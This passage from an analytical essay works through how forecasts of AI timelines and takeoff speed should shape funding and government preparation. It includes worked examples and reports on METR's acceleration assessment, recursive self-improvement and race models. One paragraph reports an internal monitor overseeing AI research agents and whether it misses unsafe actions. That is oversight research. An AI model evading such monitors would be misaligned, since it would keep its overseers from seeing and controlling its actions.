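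Ord thinks politicians may treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to prepare more for AI that arrives early. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and started betting on one.

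That would lead them to neglect projects that take years to pay off. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A five-year project that loses 20% of its value this way still beats a quicker one if, without early AI, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. If it loses half its value, it would have to do more than twice as much.

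Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. If that made quick work three times as valuable (an invented figure), a slower project that lost half its value would have to start out more than six times as good as the quick work to remain the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best after these adjustments about half the time.

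This guess is hard to check, and his examples are favourable. They include his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable giving and which now has more than 10,000 members. Most books and new organisations have much less influence. A person considering a long project should compare the average result of similar projects, including the failures, with what they could do this year. The risk that the project would fail anyway may matter more to the decision than the chance that AI comes first.

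Takeoff speed also affects how much value a late project loses. If takeoff begins in the project's third year, the work may be useless if takeoff is fast, but a slow takeoff could let the project finish with years left for people to use it.

### Specialists in a community that hedges

Ord wants the community as a whole to prepare for all the plausible dates, but he does not think each person has to. Someone with an unusual chance to rise in government over ten years can take it while somebody else works on next year's models.

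The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other funders spend $10 million on fast takeoff and $80 million on slow. With the probabilities and logarithmic returns used above, a new donor with $10 million should spend it all on fast takeoff, because the combined total will then be split 20 to 80. The donor's own spending looks like an extreme bet, but it brings the community's total spending to the right balance between the two scenarios.

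Once the community has the right split, a small additional donor can do equally well by supporting either kind of work, so even modest evidence can improve their choice. If only this donor hears the 80% accurate forecast and gives to whichever kind of work it favours, their money will do 60% more good on average. They lose most of this advantage if the large funders hear the same forecast and move their money first.

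People who specialise need to know what others are doing, and Ord admits that the community's full portfolio is hard to know. If 50 funders all assume that somebody else is preparing for slow takeoff, none of them will prepare for it. A survey of current spending could help these funders more than another forecast, and it would probably be easier to produce.

People may also avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work obsolete. Ord warns that minimising regret is different from maximising impact. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, while a long one does 1.9 units if it finishes in time but has a 20% chance of being too late and doing nothing. The long project has the higher expected value, at 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 units. But someone who chooses it misses out on 1 unit if AI arrives too early, while someone who chooses the quick project misses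 out on only 0.9 if it doesn't. Someone minimising their largest possible regret would therefore choose the quick project, and would do about a third less good on average.

### Whether preparing too much is cheaper than preparing too little

Many people argue that governments should prepare for advanced AI to arrive early because preparing too much would do less harm than preparing too little. A 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues presents both sides of this argument. Language models drafted most of the report, so it is more useful as a summary of the debate than as independent evidence for either side.

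If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and legislators may pass laws in a panic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring systems earlier than necessary, but these will have been useful in the meantime.

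But money and attention given to speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Early regulation can also stop people from using AI to defend against threats such as cyberattacks. Officials may give these drawbacks too little weight because they are spread over many people and years, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The asymmetry argument also has no obvious stopping point, since anyone can defend one more safety measure by mentioning a small chance of catastrophe.

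Winter and Bullock (2026) make an especially strong version of the argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers they might need later. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money would justify its cost a thousand times over if it had a 5% chance of helping with a transition as important as the Industrial Revolution.

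For that to be true, a measure that worked would have to be worth 20,000 times what it cost. Some might be, but we can't tell which ones from the argument. The same argument would support hundreds of competing proposals equally well, and a government with a limited number of AI experts would still have to choose among them. It should usually put a measure with a 50% chance of helping ahead of one with a 5% chance.

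Winter and Bullock exclude measures that would seriously slow innovation, which answers part of the case against preparing too much. Their proposal is easier to criticize on government power, because the harm from preparing too much depends on the kind of preparation. Broad emergency powers may do a lot of harm if a government uses them at the wrong time, while a testing laboratory does little harm if nobody needs it.

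Sarma and colleagues respond to the disagreement by separating policies that make sense under any timeline from those that depend on a particular timeline. They put expertise, evaluation and international forums in the first group. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes it is further off. Officials should state such assumptions openly and reconsider the policy when the evidence changes.

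Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the supposedly robust preparations in this classification would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. An evaluation institute that needs five years to become competent would help if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2050, but not if it arrives in 2028. The value of a policy that doesn't depend on a particular technology may still depend on when AI arrives, so governments that take early AI seriously should also fund something that works within a year.

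### Resilience without probabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject weighting scenarios by probability. They argue that sound probabilities come either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

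They recommend resilience instead, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They think three kinds of policy will help however AI develops:

- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

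The value of a fourth kind of policy depends on the scenario. Releasing AI models openly and encouraging competition would prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful and help defenders get good tools. But if superintelligence is possible, the same policies could make it harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few organisations has the opposite advantages and risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously pursuing openness for now and being ready to change course.

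In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can gain little time. Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws. These tools have long been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them to make systems safer. To guard against biological weapons, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

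Governments have nevertheless done little of this. Kapoor and Narayanan think one reason is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a practical problem for their own strategy, because a fast takeoff would leave slow institutions no time to improve. Resilience also works only if people survive the first serious failure and can learn from it, which is a reasonable assumption for most cyberattacks but would not be for an AI takeover.

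Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of near-term superintelligence, but their advice implies that it is below some threshold. If they thought superintelligence was 90% likely within two years, they would presumably not recommend open models, even cautiously. Being ready to change course helps less with open models than with most policies, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

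The foundation could hedge because work on fast takeoff would do no harm if takeoff turned out to be slow. But openness and restriction work against each other, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between them will help. A government that restricts half of all powerful models may concentrate the market and still fail to contain the technology. The government's decision is closer to the commenter's all-or-nothing choice, in which a forecast is useful only if it can move the probability across a threshold.

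### What robust actions leave for forecasts to do

An option that works well in either scenario makes a forecast less valuable, but seldom worthless. Suppose the foundation with $10 million can also pay for general work, such as training evaluators, and that in either scenario a dollar of general work does as much good as 80 cents (an invented figure) of work specialised for that scenario. Under logarithmic returns, the foundation should put its whole budget into general work. If it were certain which scenario was coming, it could still switch to specialised work and do the same good for 20 cents less per dollar.

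| | Without general work | With general work |
|---|---|---|
| Value of certainty | 39% of the budget | 20% |
| Value of an 80% accurate forecast | 12% | 5% |

The 80% accurate forecast still has some value because a prediction of slow takeoff makes specialised work attractive again. The foundation would then move about 71% of its money to preparing for slow takeoff. After a prediction of fast takeoff, it would leave all its money in general work.

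Sarma and colleagues consider the same problem from a government's point of view. They argue that better forecasting is useful even if the best strategy is to stay adaptable, because an adaptable government needs to know when to adapt. Officials can use good indicators to decide what to watch, and good tests to check whether an AI has really improved or has merely learned to pass the test. Both help them decide when to reconsider a policy that depends on a timeline. Forecasters can help with this without naming the right year, as long as they reduce the risk that officials will be surprised.

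This answer gives more reason to measure current AI progress than to predict it years ahead. A government that builds expertise under every scenario gains little from moving its estimate of fast takeoff from 20% to 25%. It could gain much more from learning that AI now does most of the research at a leading company, because that might change its policy on open models or emergency powers. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to help distinguish robust investments from those that only seem robust. The evaluation institute, for example, takes five years to mature, so even a rough probability that takeoff will start within that time would help a government decide how much to spend on something faster.

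## When the answer arrives: forecasting early or waiting for signs

A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and gives people information they would not otherwise have had in time. A government that could always see a fast takeoff coming in time would not need to forecast one, because it could wait for a clear sign and then prepare.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast takeoff has a probability of 30%. Being unprepared for it would mean a loss of 100, which preparing would entirely prevent. Preparing now means a loss of 20 whether or not fast takeoff happens. Never preparing means an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so preparing now is better.

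People could also wait for a sign of fast takeoff and prepare only if they see one. Let *r* now stand for the probability that the sign comes in time if a fast takeoff is on its way. Assume for the moment that there are no false alarms. Then:

cost of waiting = 0.3 × [*r* × 20 + (1 − *r*) × 100] = 30 − 24*r*

Waiting has a lower expected loss than preparing now if *r*, the chance that the sign works, is above about 42%. This can hold even if the sign fails more than half the time because there is a 70% chance that no fast takeoff is coming, in which case people who wait avoid the loss of 20 from preparing.

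Someone who knew the answer from the start would prepare only before a fast takeoff, for an average loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. If no sign comes in time, this knowledge reduces the average loss by 20 − 6 = 14. If *r* is 0.8, the average loss from waiting is 10.8, so the knowledge reduces it by 4.8. If the sign always comes in time, the knowledge doesn't reduce the loss at all.

A less reliable forecast loses value in the same way. One that is 80% accurate in either scenario is worth 6.4 if no sign will come, but only about 1 if a sign would come in time 80% of the time (*r* = 0.8). That chance of a sign also raises the probability of fast takeoff above which people should prepare now rather than wait, from 20% to 56%.

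False alarms make waiting less attractive because they lead people to pay for preparations they don't need. A sign that appeared in every scenario would only postpone the cost of 20. In this example, making the sign more sensitive is still worthwhile if each extra percentage point of fast takeoffs detected adds fewer than about 1.7 percentage points of false alarms. The calculation leaves out the danger that officials who have prepared twice for nothing may ignore the third alarm.

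### Lead times

An action's lead time is how long the action takes to start working after someone decides on it. The same sign can come early enough for one action and too late for another. Now suppose the sign is equally likely to come at any moment in the last 24 months before a fast takeoff. The other costs stay the same.

| Lead time of the preparation | Chance that the sign comes in time | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice | Value of perfect early knowledge |
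|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 87.5% | 9 | Wait | 3 |
| 12 months | 50% | 18 | Wait | 12 |
| 18 months | 25% | 24 | Prepare now | 14 |
| 3 years | 0% | 30 | Prepare now | 14 |

An early forecast is much more useful to someone planning a new evaluation institute than to someone who can issue an emergency order within weeks.

People can also shorten the lead time. If spending 3 now on legal drafts and training cut it from 18 months to 3 months, waiting would cost 3 + 9 = 12 on average. Preparing in full now would cost 20, so waiting would save 8 even if forecasts didn't improve.

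Forecasting also takes time. If a fast takeoff could begin in four years and preparation takes three, officials have to decide within a year whether to prepare. A two-year study of takeoff speed would finish too late to inform that decision.

### Why fast takeoff gives the least warning

By definition, the world changes little before a fast takeoff, so there may be few signs of one. Early forecasts are most valuable for this scenario, but forecasters also have the least evidence about it. A slow takeoff produces evidence over several years, so people can correct many of their early mistakes.

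Seeing no signs of a fast takeoff is only slightly reassuring. If half of all fast takeoffs would give a sign in time, seeing none lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 18%. If only a fifth would, the probability falls to 26%, and preparing remains the better choice in the example.

Experts at a July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about how likely automated research was to greatly speed up AI progress, but they concluded that the possibility justified preparing now. The calculation supports preparing now most strongly for preparations with long lead times. People can reasonably wait to make quick preparations if they have a good way of seeing what happens inside AI companies.

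### How much of the research AI does

Sarma and colleagues think the best leading indicator of rapid gains in ability is how much AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed several ways to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers the share of research that AI does, people's oversight of AI agents, and how computing power is divided.

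The 26% that GovAI cites for research comes from a prototype index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August. AI led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and no work reached AL5.

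According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this share and that using AI to rate AI's own work is risky. Another company could get a different percentage from the same records.

Even an accurate measure of AI's share of research work would not show how fast research was going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since people have to check what it produces. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may have to do more of the research just to keep progress at its present pace.

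The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. The low block rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things.

### How much faster models are improving

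The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the speed-up directly. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

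METR considered the real speed-up even less certain than that interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

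Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. On average, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues report that experienced programmers in an earlier METR trial were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

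People outside Anthropic would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its pace. Unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

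Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. As a result, the public cannot check an important sign.

The investigation and the writing took about 12 weeks. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in 24 weeks. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

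### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Progress can speed up for a while even if AI can't keep it accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI's abilities would keep growing faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham works at METR, which also funded the research, so the paper is not entirely independent of the study at Anthropic.

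Their model follows a loop. Better AI increases the effective amount of research, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

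The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power. In Forethought's simple model of the software loop, the only requirement is that the return exceed 1, but Cunningham and colleagues also allow the other two links to be weak.

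Some researchers estimate that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents became available, which is about 60% of what is needed. But they see evidence that the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

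This result is compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of progress while companies are adding staff and chips, even though the acceleration would fade if those additions stopped.

The estimate of 60% is very rough. Published estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold. If we assume, for illustration, that research effort triples every year, the return to research is log 3.5 / log 3 = 1.1 on the lower estimate and log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 on the higher. A difference that large could put the loop above the threshold. But if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is weaker than 60%.

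The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's use to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. The acceleration would then stop until AI could improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and think they are likely because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others.

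An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to test, without becoming much better at most economically useful work.

AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much computing power they use to train models, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models that do research. Regular figures would let outsiders estimate in advance when the product might pass 1.

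### Which signs would change people's minds

A sign is useful only to people whose beliefs it would change. Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. They asked about a threefold acceleration before 2029, which they defined as two years in which AI's effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

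The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The survey then asked for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event has happened. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench test, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

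Suppose a funder would start emergency preparations if the probability of a threefold acceleration passed 15%. If they agreed with the typical superforecaster, they would wait until AI succeeded at month-long projects, and would have good reason to pay for tests of whether it can. If they agreed with the typical expert, they would have started already. The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by factors of thousands, so it is a better guide to which signs to study than to the probabilities.

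### Commitments tied to triggers

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will prompt them to act or reassess. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if the trigger occurs. People who disagree about takeoff can sometimes agree on such a promise. For example, someone who expects no intelligence explosion can accept strict rules for one because they don't expect the rules to apply.

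The trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. Suppose the danger begins when one index point makes AI research 15% more productive, and that this figure rises by one percentage point every three months. If the response takes a year, the trigger should be 11%, or 10% if measuring the figure takes another three months. Nobody can yet measure it that precisely, so a cautious government would set the trigger lower and accept more false alarms.

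People may also watch for the wrong event. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. This judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found the argument inadequate that May, partly because it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

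Anthropic's scaling policy, which links its safeguards to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, defined as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. After reading METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That is debatable, because METR's estimate of the speedup is 1.9, just below 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, which is 80% of the extra 0.9, the estimate falls to about 1.7. People would also have to agree on how long a doubling must last to be "sustained".

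ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own view of where it stood against the policy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, which gave it a strong interest in whether it had crossed its own threshold. Someone else should therefore make the final judgement, with access to the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

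Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. For example, governments should reconsider the assumption that advanced AI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they doubt that these triggers should set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. They think thresholds are hard to define in advance, people will dispute what they mean when they are reached, and the right response will depend on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

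These are good reasons not to let one test score shut down a company. The history is weaker evidence against commitments, though, because governments had not promised to act when AI passed those examinations. If a trigger only starts a discussion, that discussion adds to the lead time. One compromise is a temporary measure that begins automatically and ends after 60 days unless officials renew it. Restrictions set off by a false alarm would then end after two months, and officials would have time to examine the evidence without losing the chance to act.

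Triggers also have to suit the danger. Sarma and colleagues want to base security measures on what a model can do before it is released, because a model that can help design a pathogen is already dangerous inside the company that built it. Governments would therefore need access to unreleased models and the staff to test them. They would also need frequent results, because a yearly assessment could miss most of a takeoff that lasted months.

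## When actions and forecasts change which scenario occurs

Laws, investments and research plans may affect how fast takeoff goes. Forecasts may affect it too, because companies and governments read them and respond. The calculations so far leave out these effects, as if people could prepare for takeoff but not change it.

### Choices that change the odds

An example with invented numbers shows why Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing strategy. Suppose fast takeoff has a probability of 40%, and the chance of a good outcome is 20% if takeoff is fast and 60% if it is slow. The overall chance is:

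0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%

A funder can support either a treaty that would cut the probability of fast takeoff to 30%, or technical research that would raise the chance of success in a fast takeoff to 25%:

treaty: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%

research: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 60% = 46%

The treaty adds four percentage points and the research adds two. A funder who assumed a fast takeoff would think the research added five points and the treaty none, and would wrongly choose the research.

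The treaty does well here because success is 40 percentage points more likely in a slow takeoff. If the chance of success in a slow takeoff were only 30%, the treaty would add one point and the research would still add two. Anyone who wants to influence takeoff speed needs to know how much their action would change the odds of a slow takeoff and how much better a slow takeoff would be.

### Conditional forecasts

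The funder needs two probabilities of fast takeoff, one with the treaty and one without it. A single forecast that averages over both possibilities hides the difference. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. Learning that an event has a 20% chance does not tell officials whether their own policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic plans. The expected payoff of an action then becomes:

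expected payoff of *a* = sum over *s* of P(*s* if someone does *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

Conditional forecasts can mislead when the same evidence affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose AI progress has a 50% chance of looking alarming and otherwise looks calm. Without a treaty, the chance of fast takeoff is 60% if progress looks alarming and 20% if it looks calm. A treaty lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. Governments sign one in 80% of alarming cases but only 20% of calm ones.

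A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then give fast takeoff a 42% chance if governments sign and 28% if they don't. This makes the treaty look harmful, because governments mostly sign it when the danger is already high. To learn what the treaty would do, officials should ask for separate forecasts for alarming and calm conditions, or ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether governments sign.

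### OpenAI's argument for moving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines and slow takeoff the safest combination. They thought that if AGI came soon, developers could coordinate more easily, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

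In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders reconstruct the argument for this path, although neither fully accepts it. They concede that long timelines would be safer still if takeoff were just as slow, but the argument is that people may not be able to have both long timelines and a slow takeoff. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them acknowledged the risks. Later there might be more leaders, some of them Chinese or less cautious. Chips would also keep accumulating during a ban on large training runs, so AI might jump ahead when the ban ended.

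The argument also depends on time being worth more during takeoff than before it, because researchers could then study very powerful systems directly. One commenter guesses, without offering data, that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by three months. If so, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another commenter, also without data, thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

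Another commenter objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. They have more control over how soon AGI arrives than over takeoff speed, which depends largely on the technology, so they might get the short timelines without the slow takeoff.

A reply compares two worlds. In the first, technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so the chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is easier, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. But nearly all the difference comes from the guess that accelerating would add 45 points in the second world. If it added only five points there and lowered the chance by ten in the first, accelerating would improve the overall odds only if the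 second world's probability were above two-thirds.

The overhang argument is also weaker if demand from AI companies pays for new chip factories. A company that moved early would use up spare computing power but also encourage chipmakers to produce more. And a slow takeoff would give companies more years of commercial pressure to release unsafe systems.

OpenAI also had a financial interest in the conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's statement to a hypothetical ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The argument might still be right, but someone other than the company should estimate how acceleration affects takeoff speed.

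That estimate has to separate the evidence that early AGI provides about takeoff speed from the effect of hastening AGI. Davidson argued that if AGI arrives early because it is easy to build, takeoff will probably be faster. OpenAI claimed that making AGI arrive earlier would slow takeoff by using up the overhang. Both could be true, and a forecast of takeoff speed "if AGI arrives by 2030" would mix the evidence with the effect.

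OpenAI has since described AGI as the result of steady improvements instead of a single dramatic breakthrough, according to The Decoder. This fits the 2023 hope for a smooth takeoff, though a smooth takeoff can still be quick. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting, but people still set research priorities and helped with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. If automated research brings AGI sooner, it could also speed up the takeoff that follows, a possibility missing from the argument about spare chips.

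Altman also supported calls that month to slow development. This fits the 2023 argument if he thinks takeoff has begun or is close, because the purpose of moving early was to have more time at that stage.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can help make itself true. In the 1960s, Gordon Moore tracked several features of computer chips and found that the number of transistors per chip followed a smooth curve, later known as Moore's law. The Semiconductor Industry Association eventually adopted the curve in its official plans (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that the law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

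The shared target helped chipmakers and investors plan together, but they could not have met it if the chips had been impossible to make. Similarly, a forecast of an intelligence explosion might attract money and talent to automated research, but it would not produce the explosion if returns to that research diminished too quickly.

Other forecasts become less accurate because people act on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast takeoff has a 40% probability if nobody publishes a forecast. For every 10 points in a published forecast, governments take precautions that lower the probability by 5 points. If forecasters publish 40%, the probability falls to 20%, and their forecast looks too high. A forecast of about 27% would be accurate, but governments would take fewer precautions, and the probability would be about 27% instead of 20%. Conditional forecasts avoid this conflict between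 accuracy and safety. Forecasters can say that the probability is 40% without new precautions and 20% with them, and both statements stay true whatever governments do.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. If investors put much more money into automated research whenever the published probability of fast takeoff is above 50%, the true probability might be 60% after such a forecast and 30% otherwise. Forecasts of 30% and 60% would then both be accurate. Using the chances of success from the treaty example, the chance of a good outcome is 48% after the 30% forecast and 36% after the 60% forecast. A forecaster's accuracy score would not show this difference. Publishing only the more convenient number would damage trust in the forecaster, so it would be better to explain that investors' reactions could lead to either result.

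Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that warnings about AI that improves itself might encourage people to build it and so produce a faster takeoff. This was a stronger reason to stay silent in 2014 than it is now. Leading companies already measure how much of their own research AI does, so another general warning is unlikely to give them the idea. But a detailed account of which methods speed up research might still help them.

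### How information can make a race more dangerous

Blackwell's guarantee that better information does no harm applies only to a single decision-maker. When rivals are racing, each may respond to better information in a way that endangers everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could happen.

Each team in the model has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

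A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the result depends on what they know:

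- If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose the same *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d* / µ, and winning is worth *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *d* to the chance of disaster. The gain *ds* / µ equals the loss *d* / 2 when *s* is µ / 2, so they choose that level, or full safety if µ is 2 or more.
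- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / 2, up to full safety. Weak teams take more risk because they would otherwise probably lose.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. With a lead of 0.3, a safety level above 0.3 would let the other team win by dropping all its precautions.

The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger µ means capability matters more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

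| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

With µ at 3 and enmity at 1, publishing both teams' capabilities doubles the risk. The winner takes risks only if both teams are fairly weak when capabilities are private, but when they are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, however, publishing them makes the race safer.

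In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing, but that is hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to this position in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but companies that constantly test their own models are not close to it. The race model also lets each team choose its safety level only once, and the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can decide the race.

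Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, state 1 wins with probability:

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

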